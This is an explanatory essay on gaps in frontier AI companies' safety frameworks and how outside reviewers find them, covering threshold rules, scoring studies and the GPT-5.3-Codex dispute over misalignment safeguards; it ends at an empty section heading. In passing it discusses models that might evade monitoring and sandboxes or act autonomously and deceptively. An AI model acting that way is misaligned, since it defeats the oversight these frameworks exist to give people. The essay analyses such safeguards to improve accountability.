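# Governance Gaps in Frontier AI Frameworks and How Outside Experts Find Them

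## What safety frameworks promise and what counts as a gap in them

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about the dangers of its most capable models. "Frontier" means the most advanced general-purpose AI at a given time, currently the newest models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The framework lists the dangerous abilities the developer tests for, the level of each ability that requires action, and what the developer will then do, from adding a filter to halting the model's development.

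METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2023, and the first one appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The idea spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, agreeing to publish frameworks of their own. Four more signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

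Company frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so if a company's framework leaves something out, the law may not enforce it.

Four safety frameworks are the best known. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI, the maker of Grok, has a Risk Management Framework.

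### From dangerous ability to safeguard

OpenAI's rules on hacking show how the parts of a framework fit together. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with five criteria for choosing which abilities to track. Someone must be able to describe a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be severe, out of reach without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

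For each area, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", at which it must add safeguards or stop. In cybersecurity, a model is at "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by running a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. It is at "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a stated goal.

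Every covered model then goes through automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI has fixed in advance. If the results show that more evidence is needed, the company can order a "deep dive", such as human experts trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, or a laboratory study by an outside group.

The required safeguards depend on which threshold a model reaches. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model acting contrary to the company's intentions ("misalignment") before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

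OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. For major releases, OpenAI then publishes what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a model. The company may redact or summarise this information.

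Deciding whether a model meets a threshold is not entirely mechanical and takes judgement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, Astra. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. For some weeks, the company therefore had to decide how to treat a model that might have met the threshold.

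Other companies arrange the same parts differently. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, its staff identify the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and ask what minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one. xAI puts more weight on numbers, though in the passage METR reproduces, it says it "may utilize" its thresholds and metrics. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with two columns of safeguards. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second lists the more demanding safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the second column unilaterally.

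The frameworks also differ in how much they contain. METR found that all twelve include deployment safeguards, nine capability thresholds, and eight conditions for halting development, while only seven state an intention to test for a model's full capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that many of the measures are voluntary and that the level of risk a company accepts is often implicit. A reader has to infer that level from the company's chosen response, because the framework gives no measured link between a capability and real-world harm.

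### Gaps, breaches and disagreements

A governance gap is a risk or situation that the rules fail to address even if a company follows them fully. The rules may not cover it, may not be triggered by it, or may not provide for measurement, checking or enforcement. A breach is a failure to follow the rules. The two need different remedies because better compliance does not close a gap.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and published some clear examples of breaches, which it keeps on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

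The same review describes a less clear-cut case, in which Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy named for testing autonomy. Under one reading of an ambiguous passage, Anthropic breached the policy by not amending it as well, while under the other there was no breach and the fault lay in the wording. Outsiders who find an unclear rule will often be in this position, and probably do best to report the ambiguity without alleging a breach.

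A disagreement about acceptable risk is different from a gap in a framework. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet the newer document's threshold but not the older one's. A critic may well think the older threshold is too high, but they would be disputing a choice that OpenAI made openly and explained as a way to match attention to the size of the harm.

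One workable test is whether the company's own stated aim covers the omitted case. If it does, the omission is a gap, but if the company knowingly left the case out, the dispute is about how much risk to accept. The test does not settle every case, because the answer can depend on what models will be able to do. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society at large. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to OpenAI's own earlier threshold, which described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action. If a model could produce such content, severe harm in OpenAI's sense seems quite possible, and the omission is a gap. If no model will come near that threshold, OpenAI has merely set different priorities from Mowshowitz.

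### Where gaps arise

Coverage comes first, because a framework's other commitments don't help with a risk or setting it leaves out. A common example is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further and covers significant agents that only employees use, if they represent a substantial advance. A company can also do more than its framework says. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

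Even when a framework covers a risk, its rules apply only once a trigger is met. OpenAI tests a new or updated deployment if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. If a model is below the High level, smaller models that OpenAI derives from it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. In both cases, the trigger depends on what the company considers a significant increase in capability.

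Measurement can fail even when the trigger works. A test may be too easy, too hard or about the wrong thing, and some tests become less informative as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

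A framework's safeguards can also fail to match the danger they are meant to address. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) compared OpenAI's old and new texts and noticed that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's table of thresholds supports this. For a model at High in AI self-improvement, the table requires security controls, which protect the model from theft. It lists no safeguards at that level against the model itself, although OpenAI names loss of human control among the dangers of further progress in self-improvement.

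The people who make decisions and check them are mostly insiders. OpenAI brings in third-party evaluators if it decides a release needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. An outside review is required if the report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Either those two people, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a supervisory role in the company, decides whether it omits that much. The Trust can also ask for a review on its own initiative. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check that it followed its main procedures, but this check does not cover substantive outcomes. It could catch a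 breach but would miss most gaps.

Finally, the company can change the rules. Anthropic's board approves amendments in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. OpenAI reserves a narrower power to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI decides whether it has met most of those conditions.

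### What outsiders can work from

An outside expert, meaning anyone not on the developer's payroll who examines its rules or models, has six main kinds of material to work from, and each is incomplete.

| Material | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Policy texts and earlier versions | Exact duties and exceptions; what the company added, softened or removed | How staff read unclear passages; practices that nobody wrote down |
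| System cards and risk reports | Which tests the company ran, the scores, its reasons for release | Redacted passages; details of method |
| Public benchmarks | How models compare and how fast scores rise | Whether a score bears on the threshold; results of unreleased models |
| The released model | What it does and refuses, and what a skilled user can get out of it | Versions without refusals; internal monitoring |
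| Incident reports | How the rules performed in a real event | Incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed |
| Confidential access | Unredacted evidence, sometimes internal models | From the public, most of what the reviewer saw |

Reading a published policy is the easiest way to find a gap in it, and it can be enough even without access to any model. Anthropic publishes most new versions of its policy with the changes marked. After it released version 3.0 in February 2026, readers pointed out that its threshold for AI-driven research was ambiguous. "Doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, which are very different conditions because doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress in capabilities. Anthropic clarified in early April that it meant capabilities.

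System cards contain more information but are harder to use. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluation reports tend to omit details, which makes the results difficult to interpret. Giving outside reviewers confidential access solves much of this problem, but the public must then take the reviewers' word for what they find. Anthropic's terms for external reviewers are meant to limit this drawback. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company and of its redactions.

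### What a critic must know about capabilities

Readers can see the mismatch that Stein-Perlman found from the text alone, but many other gaps are visible only to someone who knows roughly what current models can do. A rule that exempts models too weak to run unattended for an hour was harmless when no model could, and a critic whose knowledge of models is out of date would still think it harmless. Critics also need to know what a test measures, how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, and how fast that ability is growing.

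A proxy evaluation is a test that stands in for an ability nobody can measure directly. No company will ask a novice to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information across five stages of the process, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Someone then has to justify inferring the real ability from the score. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not prove that it has. Even ruling out a threshold works only if any model with the real ability would do well on the test. If a dangerous model could fail because the test has a quirky format or demands an irrelevant skill, a low score does not rule out the ability, so a critic should ask about this before looking at the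 score.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. OpenAI's policy is to use the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), but it still treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic's early tests show why. They lacked chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Which figure is right, 10% or 65%, depends on whether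 a real attacker could retry and recognise a success. A system card that reports either figure without the number of attempts is close to uninformative.

Growth is easiest to discuss in terms of a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. At a 50% success rate, a model with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person three hours. The model itself doesn't necessarily work for three hours, and it may not be able to do every three-hour job, because the figure applies only to the kinds of task in the test. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

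This arithmetic matters for rules that look purely administrative, such as how often a developer tests its models. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. One of its benchmarks at the time consisted of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Suppose, for illustration, that horizons double every four months. They would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. A developer that tested a model with a three-hour horizon could six months later have one with a horizon of eight and a half hours, beyond the benchmark's range, and still be on schedule. The longer interval may have been right anyway if it allowed better elicitation, but nobody can weigh that benefit against the growth between tests without an estimate of the growth rate.

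### An invented rule, checked in order

A hypothetical company says it aims to keep its models from causing serious cyberattacks. Its framework contains this rule: "Before the public release of a new model, we will test it on simulated break-ins to office networks. If it succeeds in more than half of its attempts, we will monitor customer accounts for signs of hacking. Our head of safety decides whether this condition holds. We may revise this policy at any time." The newest model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the company releases it without monitoring.

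The company has complied with the rule. Skipping the test would have been a breach rather than a gap, and a critic who prefers a limit of one in ten is disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable. Going through the rule piece by piece reveals the gaps.

The rule applies only after public release. If engineers used the model for two months before then, with access to the company's servers and the internet, the rule does not cover what the model did there. It also covers attacks only on office networks, which leaves out attacks on other targets, such as a power station's control systems.

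Suppose a framework requires testing only for a "new model". Six months after testing a model, the company connects it to much better hacking tools. Its practical ability may have jumped, but the company doesn't have to test it again because the model isn't new.

The 20% measures success on single attempts. An intruder who can try four times against the same kind of target has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of succeeding at least once, which is above the company's limit. That figure assumes the attempts are independent and a failed one does not alert the defenders. A critic needs some knowledge of real attacks to judge whether those assumptions are fair. Noticing the problem at all requires knowing the number of attempts, which the company may not have published.

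Suppose the model had scored 60% and the safeguard had taken effect. Monitoring customer accounts might catch a customer who uses the model to hack, but it would not catch a thief who copied the model and ran it elsewhere, or the model acting on its own inside the company.

No one outside the company sees the test logs, so outsiders can't tell whether the head of safety has made the right decision. This gap exists even if the head of safety is scrupulous and always right. Giving an independent reviewer access to the logs would close it without changing the threshold.

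Under the last sentence of the rule, if the next model scores 60%, the company can raise the limit to 80% the day before release and again have no obligation to monitor. The revised text would not show that the limit had changed, so a critic would need a copy of the old version to find out.

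## Studies that score every company's framework against a checklist

Some outside experts list what a good safety framework should contain and score every company's framework against that list. The scores also show what the industry as a whole leaves out, which is hard to see when reading one framework at a time.

In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) drew on it in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for part of their case for public scoring. Companies care about their reputations, so a poor grade may push them to improve, and a company can see where to start from an assessment of its own work. Stelling and her co-authors represent SaferAI, a French risk management nonprofit that published its first ratings of AI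 companies in October 2024.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier SaferAI paper that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: how the company finds out what could go wrong;
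- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that;
- risk treatment: which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work;
- risk governance: who makes the decisions, and who can challenge them.

Raters give each framework one of seven marks, from 0% to 100%, on each criterion. A 0% means the framework does not mention the topic, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the raters would ask for nothing more. A promise that the company "will" do something gets a higher mark than a statement that it "may" do so.

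One criterion is whether a framework defines the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. A description of a scenario is enough. Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in every area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI got 50%. It gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control over a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

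These marks are then weighted at several levels. The criterion makes up a third of the score for having a defined tolerance, which makes up 80% of the score for setting one, which makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, which makes up 25% of the total. The criterion is therefore worth about 2.3% of the total (1/3 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25). Meta's 75% adds about 1.75 points to its overall score of 21%, and Google DeepMind's 10% adds about a quarter of a point to its 20%.

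The first version of the study, from December 2025, gave overall scores between 8% and 35%. A March 2026 revision changed the range to 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, at 24%. The Canadian company Cohere scored lowest.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 52% in the first version of the study and 54% in the revision, three times the median. It would score 75% in governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% in risk analysis, where the median is 17%. They tentatively suggest that good governance practices exist but few companies adopt them, whereas nobody may yet have worked out how to do risk analysis for frontier AI. If that's right, a regulator could reasonably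 demand better governance now, but meeting a demand for better risk analysis would require some new research.

### What almost every framework leaves out

The first version named three nearly universal gaps: companies did not put a number on the risk they would accept, specify a capability threshold for pausing development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The revision gives less prominence to pausing and names weak safeguards against loss of control in its place.

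A quantitative risk tolerance combines a probability with a severity. Stelling and colleagues give the example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company has anything like this. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths, includes a severity but no probability, so OpenAI scored 10% on a criterion that requires both. Without a stated limit on the probability of such harm, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's thresholds are too high.

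Companies may not be able to close this gap today. To state a tolerance honestly, a company needs a way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and Bengio and colleagues found no measured link between capabilities and real-world harm in current frameworks. A company that wrote "less than 1%" would score higher on the checklist without knowing whether the figure was true. But even a figure the company cannot yet verify would give critics something definite to dispute, unlike the words "severe" and "acceptable."

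The highest score for pausing is 50%, shared by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical threshold but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's commitment applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if another model had the same ability. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic earned its score for a commitment it removed in February 2026.

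METR, by contrast, found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks. The findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework contained such a condition, while the SaferAI study graded how clear and binding it was.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on searching for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. This criterion covers practices such as open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Without such a search, a company can run every required test and still miss a dangerous ability that its framework does not name. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated workstream to identify new categories of risk, so at least one company once thought this feasible. Meta does somewhat better after release, with periodic exercises to identify new threats, though its framework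 does not specify their timing or format.

The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. OpenAI describes how a safe system should behave, for instance that it cannot carry out harmful tasks autonomously, but gives no measurable standard for deciding whether a system meets this description. The mismatch that Stein-Perlman found in OpenAI's table of thresholds is therefore part of a wider weakness. No framework sets numerical standards for misuse safeguards either, such as requiring that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) succeed less than 1% of the time.

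### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers much more than frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which range from benchmark results to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then assigned the grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

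Safety frameworks form one of the index's six domains. Four of the nine companies (DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) have not published one. The other five also appear in the SaferAI study:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Future of Life Institute: framework grade | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
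| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The reviewers agreed with SaferAI that thresholds are rarely quantitative. They also worried that companies can easily lower their own requirements. The four leading companies in the table have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make their conduct depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought such clauses applied to all the developers. If each company may relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern but also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which counters that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage without stopping a careless one.

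The reviewers also complained that few frameworks give anyone clear authority to stop a deployment. At OpenAI, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without executives' agreement, and they found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. xAI's framework names no decision-maker, so the reviewers called its thresholds effectively non-binding.

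The agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks. The index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators for frameworks, and SaferAI supplied evidence for it. The reviewers made their own judgements, but they used SaferAI's criteria, so anything SaferAI left out could easily be missing from both studies.

The survey revealed information that nobody could have learned from a framework. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If an evaluator had found a serious danger, OpenAI's staff would already have been using the model widely. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before it begins. The other companies avoided this criticism because only OpenAI explained how its external tests related to internal use.

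### Raters and weights

A score means little unless two careful people would give roughly the same one. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until little disagreement remained. This probably made the scores consistent across companies, but it didn't measure how often two people scoring every framework separately would agree. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable raters could differ, especially over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions so that readers can check their scores.

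A single disagreement between raters has little effect on a company's total score. If a rater gave Meta 50% instead of 75% for its description of acceptable risk, Meta's overall score would fall by about 0.6 points. But only one point separates Meta from Google DeepMind, so two or three such disagreements could reverse their order. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is just as small. The gap between OpenAI's 33% and Cohere's 8% is far too large for such disagreements to explain.

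The index is harder to check because its reviewers could weight each indicator as they liked, not all of them graded every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A reader cannot tell whether a C means that all the reviewers gave a C or that they disagreed sharply. The absolute scores also deserve little attention, because much the same evidence yields 34% for Anthropic in one study and a B- in the other. SaferAI chose an aspirational standard and scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite, while the index took the rewrite into account.

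SaferAI's weights are at least public, so readers can see how they affect the results. If risk identification and risk analysis each counted twice as much as either treatment or governance, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by about 32% to 31%, because Anthropic's lead comes mostly from governance. Someone who thinks a company must understand a risk before good committees can help might well prefer those weights.

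G42's third place also calls for some caution. It is due in large part to the company's 38% score for governance, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Even if SaferAI scored G42 impartially, a framework written with its help is likely to contain what SaferAI looks for.

### Scores for disclosure

Companies earn points on a document checklist for what they write down. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, for describing them in nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI, which says only that it has "appropriate information security standards", got 0%. Amazon may well have better security than xAI, but the scores measure only how each company describes its security.

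Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices a company ought to make public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That is a good answer if frameworks are meant to let outsiders hold companies to account, but it does not help someone who wants to know which company is safer. The researchers draw a similar distinction in the study and conclude that current frameworks work better as records of internal experiments than as commitments outsiders can enforce.

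Legal caution may also discourage companies from making the precise promises that raise their scores. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so each such promise gives the state something to enforce.

Google DeepMind objected in July 2025 that an edition of SaferAI's ratings did not take all its safety efforts into account, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. This was true and intentional. The first ratings, in 2024, had covered every public document, including system cards and research papers. SaferAI then limited the ratings to frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe something a company did only once and partly because large companies publish more. Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in 2024 but lower than Meta in 2025. Some of that reversal may reflect the narrower scope rather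 than any change in the companies' behavior.

Mistral made a different objection after it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. It told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. It cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer, so the objection is fair for some safeguards. But it could publish which dangerous abilities it tests for before release, and arguably has more reason to, because it cannot take a model back afterwards. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that his organisation had contacted Mistral many times about the survey and received no response.

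A company can also score well on disclosure and still behave poorly. xAI shares the top score of 75% for telling the public what its risks are, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, after committing to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a limitation of their method, in which they take companies' promises at face value. The index does consider conduct, but it relies mostly on public information and on companies reporting truthfully. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore advises businesses to treat the grades as a comparison of how companies govern themselves, not as a certificate that a product is safe.

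### What the words permit

An average can also hide which part of a framework is weak. Coggins and colleagues (2025) instead used an affordance analysis to examine what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, allows or merely encourages.

The question separates passages that a single score would combine. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical threshold. For models at High, it describes "potential safeguards" without firmly committing the company to each one. It also allows leadership to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. From an overall score of 50%, a reader would learn that something was missing, but not that the third passage allows the company to bypass its own advisers. This closer reading doesn't produce a ranking, and applying it to twelve frameworks would take a great deal of work.

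Scoring is better suited to tracking changes to a framework. Because SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed, it can score each new version on the same scale. In version 3.0 of its framework, released in 2025, Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0's threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024 with "substantially accelerating" it from "historical rates". It also replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". xAI's August 2025 version dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Each edit looks small, and someone reading only the new version would not know that anything had been removed. The scores fell in each case, although Stelling and colleagues note that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

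### Scoring without knowing the models

Raters need to know very little about any particular model to apply the SaferAI checklist. They need general knowledge to recognise a good description of elicitation, but they don't have to run a model, read its test results or estimate how fast it is improving. Four researchers could therefore cover twelve companies, including some whose models few outsiders have studied. But without examining the models, they are limited in the gaps they can find. The study gives the example of a company that could score well for having capability thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

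The criterion on how often companies test their models shows the difficulty. Anthropic got 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. The score doesn't measure whether the interval is short enough, which depends on how fast models are improving. OpenAI got 0% for frequency, though its framework requires testing for new deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold. That rule could work better than a fixed schedule when models improve quickly, provided the company is good at judging which deployments might plausibly reach a threshold. A critic would have to know something about the models to decide between the two rules.

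xAI's deleted thresholds are a clearer case. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version, published in August 2025, did not. A checklist can register this as a loss of precision. Grok 4, however, had come out the month before, and its results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, as Stelling and colleagues observe in a footnote. xAI had removed limits that its own model had already passed, and it took a comparison with the model's test results, which no criterion on the list calls for, to find that out.

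## GPT-5.3-Codex: a disputed condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute over the exact wording of OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI released the model, which writes software, on February 5, 2026, and for the first time treated a launch as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment in the model as well as misuse by its users. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it didn't need them because the model had not shown "long-range autonomy", roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

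If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI committed a breach. OpenAI's interpretation would mean there was no breach but would leave a gap in its framework, because the safeguards would then depend on an ability that OpenAI had no reliable way to measure.

### The wording of the two tables

OpenAI lists its thresholds in a table with separate columns for the capability, the associated risk and the safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires misuse safeguards "for external deployment" and misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment". None of the column's four entries mentions autonomy.

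Long-range autonomy appears one column to the left, in the description of the risk. The first part of that description is about people using the model to launch more attacks. The second part is about the model itself: a model that could get around OpenAI's own restraints might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. OpenAI's two examples of such restraints are monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can act without touching other systems).

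A second table covers "Research Categories", abilities that OpenAI studies but has not yet given formal thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out enough steps to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and to deceive people if the attack requires it. Next to this definition, OpenAI lists a response, which is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.

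The critics treat the safeguards column as a complete rule, under which OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards once a model is High in cybersecurity and widely used inside the company. The column's wording supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote conditions about external and internal deployment into two of the entries and could easily have added one about autonomy. The second table also supports it a little. If that table already calls for a misalignment report when a model combines High capability with long-range autonomy, a cybersecurity rule with the same condition would add little.

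OpenAI's interpretation is more plausible given the purpose of the safeguards. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI explains elsewhere in the framework that it chooses safeguards by first identifying how the associated risk could plausibly come about. In this row, the risk from the model itself arises only when combined with autonomy, so the safeguards would have little to prevent if the model lacked autonomy.

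The second table can also support OpenAI. Its row is about long-range autonomy, so the response presumably applies only to models that have it. Otherwise OpenAI would have to produce a misalignment report for every model that is High in any category, including those it had treated as High in biology, starting with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. But the response appears under the heading "Potential response", so the row is a weak basis for a firm duty on either interpretation.

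In April 2025, long before the dispute, Stein-Perlman wrote that only cybersecurity triggered misalignment safeguards, but qualified the claim with "probably". He explained in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguards might apply only alongside long-range autonomy and that this was "not clear". The same post describes OpenAI as very untrustworthy on AI safety, so he had no wish to help the company. His uncertainty is good evidence that a careful reader could find the passage ambiguous before OpenAI had anything to gain from saying so.

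Stein-Perlman also doubted that OpenAI would measure the research categories, and noted that its promise to publish test results covered only the tracked categories. Outsiders might never see the evidence on which the condition depended.

An appendix to the framework narrows the difference between the two interpretations. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, and at least one of them must cover each plausible route to severe harm. One claim is that the model lacks autonomous capability. The others concern the model's values, its obedience to instructions, oversight that catches harmful actions in time, and a system design that leaves the model no means of doing harm. Even if the rule has no condition, OpenAI could satisfy it by showing that the model lacks autonomous capability, so the interpretations lead to different results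 only when nobody knows whether the model has that capability.

| What tests show about long-range autonomy | If the rule has no condition | If the rule applies only with long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards | OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards |
| The model lacks it | The rule applies, but OpenAI can satisfy it with those tests | The rule does not apply |
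| The tests cannot settle it | OpenAI must make its case another way, such as through effective oversight | The framework gives no answer |

### The allegation and OpenAI's reply

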